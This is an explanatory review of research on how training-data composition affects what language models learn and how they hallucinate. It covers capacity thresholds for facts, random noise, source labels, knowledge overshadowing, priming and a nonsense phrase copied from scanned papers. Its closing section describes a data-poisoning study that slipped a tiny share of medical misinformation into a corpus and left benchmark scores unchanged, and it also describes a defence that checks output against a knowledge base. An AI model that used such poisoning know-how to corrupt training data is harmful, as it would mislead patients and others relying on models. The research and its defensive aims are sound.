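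Gu and colleagues trained models from Pythia, an open series made for research, on a mix of invented biographies and real web text, mostly from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational pages. They varied the share of biographies in the training text. They then tested each model by giving it the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and checking whether its continuation matched the invented fact.

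As the share of biographies in the training text increased, models started learning them abruptly rather than in proportion to that share. Models with 70 million parameters, trained on text that included 320,000 biographies, got almost nothing right when biographies made up 10% to 25% of the text. Their accuracy began to rise steadily only above 30%. Models with 410 million parameters, given 1.28 million biographies, stayed near zero up to a share of 30% and then reached 80% accuracy at 40%.

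More training barely helped below these thresholds. At a share of 20%, the researchers trained a 70-million-parameter model for 16 times as long, until it had seen each biography about 3,000 times, but its accuracy was still close to zero. The model had enough capacity to store the biographies. If they were about as detailed as Allen-Zhu and Li's, 320,000 of them would take about 15 million bits, and a model of that size should be able to hold roughly 140 million.

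The researchers explain the threshold by how training divides a model's capacity. Pretraining rewards whatever most improves the average prediction, so capacity goes first to the text where a little more of it helps most. Suppose that a model's prediction loss on web text falls with its capacity M according to

loss = C + A × M^(−α)

where C, A and α are constants. Each extra unit of capacity then helps less than the one before. The benefit of storing random facts does not shrink in this way, because each stored bit saves the same amount of loss as long as the facts are equally common. An ideal learner therefore starts to store a fact only when

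f > (1 − r) × A × α / M^(α+1)

Here f is how often the fact appears in the whole mixture, and r is the share of the mixture made up of facts. Below the threshold, the model does better on average by using all its capacity for web text, even if it could hold every fact.

The formula predicts that larger models learn rarer facts. To test this, Gu and colleagues trained models of different sizes on biographies that varied in frequency. The threshold frequency fell roughly in inverse proportion to model size raised to the power 1.15, fairly close to the predicted 1.28. At that rate, a model ten times as large can learn facts about 14 times as rare. They found a similar pattern in finished base models from the Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families, using the page views of Wikipedia articles as a rough measure of how common a fact is.

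Allen-Zhu and Li's models recovered with longer training, but the models below Gu and colleagues' threshold did not, probably because the competing text differed. Most of the biographies in Allen-Zhu and Li's junk text were new, so storing them did little to help a model predict later text. The junk seems mainly to have slowed the learning of useful facts. Gu and colleagues' web text is full of patterns, and a small model can keep improving its predictions by learning more of them, which leaves no capacity for the biographies.

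The unrelated text in this experiment came from educational web pages, so the result shows that even good text on other subjects can displace facts. The experiment is a limited guide to real corpora, however. Gu and colleagues expect the jumps to be less visible in a source such as Wikipedia, whose facts vary in difficulty and frequency, although they think the threshold still applies to individual facts.

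Two papers from 2026 continue this work. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* argues that structured knowledge takes up much of a model's capacity, leaving orders of magnitude less space for random facts than the number of parameters suggests. The argument supports an assumption in a mathematical model and is not a new measurement. *Predictable Confabulations* combines the effects of model size and topic frequency on factual recall in a single formula. Earlier researchers had studied these effects separately.

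### Random noise does little harm

Irrelevant text can also be gibberish. Ru and colleagues added sequences of randomly chosen tokens to a web corpus of 8 billion tokens, so that the sequences made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the data. They trained models with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on this data and measured how well each model predicted clean text.

With 5% noise, the prediction loss rose by only 0.2%, and with 20% noise by about 1%. Part of this increase occurred because the models saw less clean text in the same number of training steps. On text from Wikipedia and from a collection of scientific papers, the models trained with noise did slightly better than the model trained without it.

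Ru and colleagues attribute the result to how easily a model can distinguish the two kinds of text. A random string such as "lamp 7 gov seldom" almost never occurs in ordinary writing, so a model can learn that anything may follow such a string without changing what it predicts after a normal sentence. Allen-Zhu and Li's junk could not be distinguished this way, because the useless biographies looked exactly like the useful ones.

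They warn that noise might still harm later tasks, but their results only weakly support this. They used the models' internal representations to classify reviews and newsgroup posts. With a simple classifier, average accuracy was 71.2% for the clean model and 71.1% to 71.3% for the three noisy ones. The clearest drop, to 69.8%, came from a different kind of noise, concentrated on a narrow range of tokens. That drop disappeared with a slightly more complex classifier.

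None of these tests measured factual recall, which could change a lot even if average loss changed only a little. A birth date takes up a few tokens in a long document, so a model could get thousands of them wrong with little effect on its average loss. Scanning errors also differ from the noise in this experiment because they occur inside useful sentences, where a misread digit in a statute number still looks like valid text.

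### Labelling text by source

A label might help if a model does worse because it can't tell useful text from junk. Allen-Zhu and Li put one special token at the start of every useful biography. When each fact appeared 100 times, the token reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, as the table shows. With 300 appearances, the model matched the comparison model trained without junk.

Without being given the token's meaning, the model learned to store the facts that followed it, because those facts came up again. The researchers suggest that a web address could have the same effect in a real corpus. A model that sees "wikipedia.org" before many pages could learn that such pages contain facts worth storing.

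Others have since tried this on real web text:

- *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) puts the website's name before each document for the first 90% of training and leaves it out for the last 10%. The final stage is necessary because models trained only on labelled text do worse when a user's prompt has no label.
- *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) finds that adding full web addresses let a model match ordinary training on 100 billion tokens after only 60 billion. The comparison used the average score on nine tasks, with five worked examples in each prompt. Labels for quality, topic or format made no noticeable difference.
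- *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports that other labels can help if they are detailed enough. A fine-grained topic label saved 20 billion tokens out of 100 billion, while coarse labels had no noticeable effect.

These results make the effect of labels more credible outside invented biographies. But they show models reaching a given average benchmark score sooner, which can happen for many reasons besides better storage of facts, and none of the three measures how many false statements a model makes.

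### Knowing less and hallucinating more

The experiments so far show that a model can learn less because of other text in its corpus. Whether it then hallucinates more depends on what it does when it lacks an answer. Suppose it knows the answer to a share k of all questions and gets these right. Of the questions it can't answer, it attempts a share g and gets them all wrong. Then

wrong answers as a share of all questions = (1 − k) × g

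Suppose irrelevant text lowers the share of questions a model can answer correctly from 60% to 40%. A model that always answers will go from getting 40% of all questions wrong to getting 60% wrong. A model that attempts only a tenth of the questions it can't answer will go from 4% wrong to 6%. Its accuracy falls just as much, but users see only a few more wrong answers.

Allen-Zhu and Li measured stored knowledge, and Ru and colleagues measured prediction loss and classification. Gu and colleagues counted wrong completions, but their test required the model to complete the sentence, which amounts to setting g at 100%. That reasonably describes a base model, and the singleton bound of Kalai and colleagues already implies that a base model will make some errors.

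Post-training can change g a great deal, as the TruthRL experiments showed. A model that learns fewer facts because of irrelevant text therefore has more opportunities to hallucinate, but how many of them result in hallucinations depends largely on how it was trained to answer or abstain.

### Do passing mentions leave thin knowledge?

Incidental data might also raise g, by making a model more likely to answer when it lacks the knowledge. In the court judgments used to train the earlier example model, judges in injury cases may mention the drug warfarin hundreds of times without stating a dose. The model could learn that warfarin is a medicine for blood clots. If a user then asks for the usual starting dose, the terms in the question are familiar, but the model has no answer to recall and may make up a number.

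Two findings make it plausible that a model can recognise a name without knowing facts about it. Claude 3.5 Haiku recognised Andrej Karpathy's name but credited him with a paper he had not written. Gu and colleagues found a threshold for how often a fact must appear in training before a model stores it. A name appears at least as often as any single fact stated alongside it, so it could become common enough for the model to recognise while every fact about it is still too rare to store.

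This remains an inference, and there are reasons to doubt it. Karpathy's name appears very often online, so his case shows a failure with a famous name rather than one mentioned in passing. A name that appears only a few times might not become familiar to the model, which would then correctly decline to answer. The argument also applies mainly to models trained on narrow corpora, because a general model will also have been trained on medical sources about warfarin.

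Researchers could settle much of this with an experiment. They could invent a set of drugs and insert their names into a corpus of judgments 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 times, never stating a dose. They would then train an assistant on the corpus, teach it to abstain on unfamiliar questions, and ask it for the doses. The right response would always be to abstain. If thin knowledge causes hallucination, the assistant would invent doses more often for the drugs mentioned more often.

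### What stands behind the claim in surveys

Reviews of hallucination often cite poor training data as a cause, and some specifically mention irrelevant text. Cossio writes that training data with "errors, inconsistencies, or irrelevant information" contributes significantly to factually incorrect responses, citing two works from 2025.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations* (Joshi, 2025) mainly reviews guardrails, which are checks and filters placed around a model. It lists flaws in training data among the causes that researchers have not studied enough, so it only weakly supports claims about the effect of those flaws.

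The other citation, *Impact of high data quality on LLM hallucinations* (Gautam, 2025), is closer to the subject. It describes an empirical evaluation of how noise, gaps and bias in data affect hallucination rates. But the abstract gives no figures and doesn't name the models. It also covers both training data and reference data, meaning text that a model can consult when it answers. The abstract therefore doesn't establish that anyone trained models with different amounts of irrelevant text and compared how often they hallucinated.

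Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, also blame low-quality data. Much of the work they cite concerns summarisation, where some training examples pair an article with a summary containing claims that are not in the article. Such examples teach a model to add unsupported statements. The paper also cites a machine translation study that reduced hallucinations by removing repeated sentences and noisy translations. Like those summaries, a bad translation is a wrong answer used as a training target, which is a different fault from an irrelevant page.

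Lamba and colleagues appear to be mistaken about one of their examples, GPT-2. They write that it relied heavily on uncurated text from Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, and that this increased its hallucinations. But Ru and colleagues write that GPT-2 was trained on a different collection, WebText.

Other reviews are more cautious. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* says only that noisy data "may contribute" to unsupported answers, and cites two earlier surveys. Alansari and Luqman list bias, copied falsehoods, contradictions, outdated facts, rare facts and missing specialist knowledge among the data-related causes. They mention irrelevant text only as something developers filter out.

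Repetition of the claim across surveys therefore adds little evidence for it. The best support comes from the experiments on stored facts, which did not measure an assistant's hallucinations.

### What stricter filtering costs

Text on other subjects also teaches a model grammar, common words and ways of reasoning that it needs for its own task, so removing everything outside the subject could weaken the model. For example, a legal model trained without any medical text would struggle to interpret a surgeon's testimony and judge whether a hospital had been negligent.

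When Gu and colleagues replaced 30% of the web text in a 410-million-parameter model's training data with biographies, the model's average accuracy on five general tasks fell by about 2%, the largest drop they had deemed acceptable. The model had still learned almost none of the 1.28 million biographies. Formulaic biographies are about as narrow as text can be, so varied legal writing would probably lower accuracy less at the same share. But a strict filter may leave a corpus with far less than 70% general text.

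Narrow training later in development carries a similar risk. Alansari and Luqman report that fine-tuning on a single field can make a model too sensitive to that field's patterns, which makes it more likely to hallucinate on questions outside the field. A filter can also delete relevant pages by mistake. The facts on those pages then appear less often in the training data, and some may become too rare for the model to learn.

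Developers can also leave the general text in place and include fewer useful facts, repeating each one more often. In an experiment with real Wikipedia biographies, which made up 10% of the training text, Gu and colleagues discarded half the biographies at random. The model learned four times as many facts as it had from the full set.

They also tried keeping all the biographies and adding compressed versions that gave only a name, birth date and occupation. Each fact then took up far fewer tokens, so it could appear more often in the same space. When the compressed entries amounted to 30% of the length of the original biographies, the model learned about 20 times as many facts, and its loss on general text stayed within the limit the researchers had set.

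## How does incidental text come back as a wrong answer?

Irrelevant text can reduce what a model knows, but that does not explain why it gives a particular false answer. When a model names the wrong singer or mentions a laboratory technique that doesn't exist, researchers can sometimes trace the error to specific training text. Most of that text is relevant to the corpus's purpose, so it is not incidental data in the strict sense. Some of it is false, and some is true and useful but so common that it crowds out a rarer fact.

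### Words that pull out the wrong answer

A prompt describes a successful singer born in New York and ends with "He is El". A good continuation is "vis Crespo", because Elvis Crespo was born there. Olmo-7B, an open model, tended to write "ton John", although Elton John is English. Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, attribute the error to "successful singer" and "El", which together favour Elton John strongly enough to outweigh "born in New York". When they added a sentence saying that the singer never watched *The Lion King*, Elton John became even more likely. He wrote songs for the film, and "never" did not cancel the connection.

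Their account rests on subsequences. A subsequence is any selection of tokens from a text that keeps their order, even if other tokens stood between them. The association between a subsequence s of the prompt and a piece of output o is

Ψ(o, s) = log [P(o in the output, given s in the prompt) / P(o in the output)]

If s makes no difference to o, the association is zero. To estimate how likely o is after a whole prompt, Sun and colleagues add up the associations of all its subsequences:

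log P(o, given the prompt) = log P(o) + sum of Ψ(o, s)

For example, suppose "Elton John" appears in 1% of all outputs, in 5% of those where the prompt contains "singer", and in 4% of those where it contains "Lion King". If a prompt contains both, the formula gives 1% × 5 × 4 = 20%. The model hallucinates when the total for a false answer exceeds the total for the right one.

The formula assumes that the subsequences are independent, which cannot be true of "Lion" and "Lion King". A third phrase that multiplied the probability by ten would raise it to 200% in this example, which is impossible. The researchers offer the calculation as an intuition, not a rigorous proof, and it is mainly useful for separating two kinds of error. If a strong wrong association outweighs the right one, the model gives the same false answer repeatedly. If no answer has a strong association, the model picks almost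 at random, as DeepSeek-V3 did when it gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday.

### Tracing an error to its trigger

To find which words triggered a falsehood, the researchers make 512 variants of the prompt by replacing random tokens with similar ones, so that "born" might become "died". They check how often the falsehood appears when each original token remains, and keep the 20 tokens with the strongest association. They then try adding a second token to each, keep the best 20 combinations, and continue in the same way.

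They test the resulting trigger by placing it in new text, filling the gaps with random tokens in some tests and with words written by other language models in the rest. In the main comparison, where the trigger was half as long as the original prompt, the same falsehood came back 46.5% of the time in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 42.5% of the time in Olmo-7B. The best of the established methods, which rate each word's influence within a single prompt, reached 19.8% and 27.5%.

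The new method has that lead partly because it alone searches for triggers that work across many prompts. In a harder test, the trigger took up a quarter of the prompt and random tokens filled the rest. Both models still produced the falsehood more than 20% of the time, which would be very unlikely if the falsehood depended on the meaning of the whole question.

In one case, a user asked GPT-4o to summarise a paper, giving only its web address on arXiv, a site where scientists post their work. GPT-4o instead described "Adam: A Method for Stochastic Optimization", a famous paper from 2014. Fragments of the address triggered the error, including the digits 1410, which stand for October 2014. When the researchers kept those fragments, changed the other digits and put a sentence about a cat jumping over the moon in front, GPT-4o named the Adam paper again. An association between a common title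 and part of an address could explain some of the wrong references that the singleton rate does not.

Sun and colleagues also looked for the associations in Dolma, the public corpus of about 400 million documents used to train Olmo-7B. For each trigger, they calculated what share of the documents containing it also contained the falsehood. This share correlated at 0.72 with how often the model produced the falsehood when given the trigger.

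The result is only a correlation, because the researchers did not retrain the model on a changed corpus. Fame could explain part of the correlation, because a well-known name appears in many documents and many answers, whatever the trigger. A direct test would be to remove the documents that link a trigger to a falsehood, retrain the model, and check whether the error disappears.

The documents behind such an error can be entirely true, as with Elton John and *The Lion King*. They are irrelevant to the user's question but not incidental for a general model, which should learn who wrote the songs in a film. In a corpus of court judgments, a drug and a dose that happen to appear together in one witness's testimony would be incidental, and the same mechanism might attach that dose to the wrong drug. The theory predicts this, but the experiments did not measure it.

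### Common facts that hide rare ones

A model can also learn a rare fact and still give a more common one instead. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) named this knowledge overshadowing in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*. It occurs when a question sets several conditions and the model's answer fits only the dominant ones. For instance, when asked for a very famous African researcher in machine learning, a Qwen model answered with Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian.

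Much the same group then looked for a formula that predicts how often this happens. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) built training sets in which they controlled how common each answer was. One set contains six questions about where an event took place. Five, including one about a musician discovering jazz, have the answer "Dubai". The sixth says that the company Majorette decided to move its headquarters from Paris to London, and has the answer "Istanbul". The answers are deliberately arbitrary, so a model cannot get them from what it already knows.

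If the trained model answers "Dubai" to the Majorette question, the common answer has overshadowed the rare one. The relative hallucination rate is

R = P("Dubai" on the Majorette question) / P("Dubai" on the other five)

The division corrects for how well the model learned the common answer. If it says "Dubai" 90% of the time on the five questions and 18% of the time on the sixth, R is 20%. Zhang and colleagues found that

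R = α × log(P / P_c)

where P is the number of common examples per rare one, here 5, and α and P_c are constants that they fitted to the results. R therefore rises by the same amount each time P doubles. Suppose R is 20% at a ratio of 5 to 1 and 30% at 10 to 1. It should then be 40% at 20 to 1 and 50% at 40 to 1. The pattern cannot continue for ever, since in this example R would reach 100% at 1,280 to 1. The researchers tested ratios from 2 to 1 up to 100 to 1.

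They found formulas of the same shape for two other quantities. One is relative length, the length of the whole question divided by the length of the words that set it apart. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", "singer" is one of seven words, so the relative length is 7, and a model that ignored "singer" answered "Kim Jong Un". GPT-4o showed a similar effect on a question about a dead cat in Schrödinger's box, from the physics thought experiment in which a cat may be alive or dead. It correctly gave the cat a 0% chance of being alive when the question was short, but said 50% when a longer description of the box surrounded the word "dead".

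Zhang and colleagues also found, surprisingly, that overshadowing increased with model size. Gu and colleagues found that larger models can learn rarer facts. The two findings need not conflict, since a model can store a rare fact and still fail to produce it. The largest model that Zhang and colleagues tested had 13 billion parameters, which is too small to support predictions about today's leading assistants.

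The researchers obtained the formulas by training models from scratch on artificial token sequences, changing one quantity at a time. They then used the fitted formulas to predict the hallucination rates of models fine-tuned on questions about times, places, logic and other subjects. On average, the predictions were off by 8.0% of the actual rate. Because the researchers controlled the training data, their results are evidence of cause and effect, at least for small, repetitive data sets.

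The evidence from a real corpus is much weaker. The researchers asked OLMo five questions and counted related mentions in Dolma. When asked for outstanding female AI scientists, the model included two men, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. Dolma had 431 mentions of the dominant combination and none of the other, so the model may simply have had little to learn from. Five chosen examples can hardly establish a correlation, though they can illustrate one.

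A remedy called CoDA provides better evidence that the rare fact is present but hidden. It hides a word of the question, such as "African", and compares the model's probabilities with and without it. Each possible next token then gets the score

log P(token, given the full question) − log P(token, given the question with the word hidden)

Suppose the model gives Bengio a probability of 40% when "African" is hidden and 30% when it is visible, while another researcher rises from 1% to 10%. Dividing the second probability by the first gives 0.75 for Bengio and 10 for the other researcher, so CoDA picks the other researcher. On questions about when invented events took place, CoDA raised the accuracy of Llama-2-7B from 41.4% to 65.0% without further training. The model must have stored something about the extra answers it got right, so teaching it to say "I don't know" to those questions would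 have been the wrong remedy.

The overshadowing text can be accurate and relevant. The five "Dubai" examples are as legitimate as the "Istanbul" one, and they cause wrong answers only because there are more of them. Filtering a corpus for errors or off-topic pages would leave the imbalance in place.

### A learned sentence that spreads to other answers

Training text can also affect answers to logically unrelated questions. In the Google DeepMind study *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025), Sun, Aksitov and colleagues trained a model on a fanciful passage about hurricanes that links the feeling of joy to the colour vermilion. When they then asked the model to complete a sentence about the colour of polluted water, it wrote that this is "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion". It also began to describe sand and human skin as vermilion.

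The study covers 1,320 passages, each with one of 12 keywords, such as "vermilion", "Guatemala", "electrician" and "ramen". They range from plain true statements to words in random order. The researchers inserted each passage in a separate run, while the model was training on ordinary instructions or on Wikipedia. In the standard set-up, the passage took one of the eight places in each batch of training examples, for 20 to 40 batches in a row. They measured the spread, which they call priming, with test prompts on the same theme:

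priming score = average of (keyword's probability after training / its probability before)

The score is a ratio, so a high value does not always mean a visible error. A word whose probability rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 has a score of 100, but users would still rarely see it.

The best predictor of priming was the probability the model gave the keyword in its passage before training. Keywords with a probability below about one in 1,000 tended to cause priming, while more probable ones had little effect. This relationship held in the PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama model families. Priming was much weaker when the test prompt had a different theme from the passage, such as a prompt about countries or jobs after a passage about a colour.

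Two changes to the training reduced the effect:

- In the "stepping-stone" method, the researchers rewrote a passage so that intermediate ideas led up to the surprising word. They tried this on the 48 passages that had spread most. The median priming score fell by 75% in PaLM 2 and by 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original passage.
- In the "ignore-top-k" method, they discarded the largest 8% of the changes that training would have made to the model's parameters. In PaLM 2, this lowered the priming score by a median of 96%. The model still memorised the passages, and its predictions of Wikipedia text got no worse.

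The stepping-stone method made the keyword more probable while keeping the content, and it reduced the spread more than other kinds of rewriting did. This suggests that surprise causes the spread, but Sun and colleagues could not explain the mechanism. In PaLM 2, a passage spread more as the model memorised it better, which would make priming a side effect of learning, but they did not find this link in Gemma or Llama. They also do not know why discarding the largest changes works so well.

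Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that incidental text can cause a wrong answer, because the researchers altered the training data and a fantasy about hurricanes does not help teach a model to follow instructions. The passages did not have to be false to have this effect, since some were true.

However, the test passages made up a large share of the training text. In the standard set-up, a single passage made up an eighth of the text while the model was learning it. In a gentler version, the link between surprise and priming appeared after only three presentations, one every 20 batches, but that is still one example in 160. A stray sentence in a web corpus makes up a far smaller share, so the finding matters most for fine-tuning on small data sets, where Gekhman and colleagues had already found that unfamiliar facts do damage.

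### A nonsense phrase from the 1950s

In the simplest case, the model copies the text. The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" is meaningless, though it sounds like a laboratory technique. Retraction Watch (2025), a news site that follows withdrawn research, reports that a Russian chemist noticed it in 2022 in a paper that the publisher later retracted. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who searches for fake research, suggested that the phrase came from a two-column article from 1959, in which "vegetative" in the left column is directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right. Software that reads straight across the page would join them.

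The phrase may also have come from a translation mistake. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, point out that the Farsi words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot. Scanning electron microscopy is a real technique, but two Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019 used "vegetative electron microscopy" in English captions and abstracts. The phrase could have entered those papers this way, without a language model.

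Snoswell and colleagues tested whether models had picked up the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" by giving them extracts from the original papers to complete. OpenAI's GPT-3 consistently continued with the phrase, but the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The researchers compared what is publicly known about the models' training data and concluded that the most likely source was the Common Crawl web archive.

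They inferred this from the models' behaviour and did not alter any training data. GPT-3 is also far larger than GPT-2, so it might have memorised a phrase that was in both models' training data but that GPT-2 failed to store. The test also made the phrase easy to produce, because the models were completing an extract from a badly scanned paper. It shows the models had learned the phrase, but not how often they would use it when a scientist asked for help with a methods section.

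Outsiders can check such a case more directly when the training data are public. *OLMoTrace* (2025) presents a tool that finds word-for-word matches between the output of the open OLMo models and their full training data, including post-training data. A match would show which documents contain the phrase, but not which of them the model learned it from. The tool would help less with the Elton John error, because a false answer of that kind can arise from documents that never state it.

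By April 2025, the phrase appeared in 22 papers listed by Google Scholar. One described bacterial cellulose made from date syrup. Its publisher, Elsevier, first told Retraction Watch that the words were short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", and later issued a correction. Developers may train future models on these papers, which would give the models more examples to copy. A keyword filter could remove the phrase, but it would also remove the articles that explain the mistake.

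The text that causes the error here is false, or at least meaningless, but it is relevant. A developer who wants a model to know biology has good reason to include both old bacteriology articles and recent microscopy papers in the training data.

### Small amounts of false medical text

A very small amount of false text may be enough to make a model repeat errors. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) deliberately replaced 0.001% of the tokens in The Pile, a popular public training corpus, with medical misinformation. Models trained on the altered corpus were more likely to repeat medical errors than models trained on the original, but they scored just as well on the public benchmarks that researchers normally use to test medical models.

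Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that the false text made up one million of 100 billion tokens, or about 2,000 articles, and raised the amount of harmful content by 4.8%. TechSpot reports that with this amount of false text, more than 7% of the altered model's answers contained incorrect information. The 4.8% increase, which is modest, is the better measure of the false text's effect, because a model trained on the clean corpus makes medical errors too.

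The figure of 0.001% also makes the dose look smaller than it was, because the effect probably depends on how much of the text on a given subject is false. If articles about one vaccine made up 0.01% of a corpus, false articles making up 0.001% of the corpus would be about a tenth of the training text on that vaccine. TechSpot reports that the altered models also produced more harmful content on medical subjects that the false articles did not cover, so the damage went beyond copied statements.

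Alber and colleagues changed the training data themselves, so their experiment shows cause and effect. But the text they inserted was false, written to mislead, and on a subject the model was meant to learn. The experiment therefore supports the claim that false text leads to false answers, and offers no evidence about irrelevant text.

It may also be hard to prevent errors of this kind by teaching a model to abstain. A model may carry some internal sign that an answer is missing when it has never read the fact, such as someone's birthday, but it may show no such sign when it can recall a false claim it has read in hundreds of articles. Alber and colleagues therefore check the output against an outside database of established relationships between drugs, diseases and other medical concepts. The check caught 91.9% of harmful passages. They also report an F1 score of 85.7%, which combines the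 share of harmful passages caught with the share of alarms that were correct. Together, the two figures imply that about one alarm in five was false.
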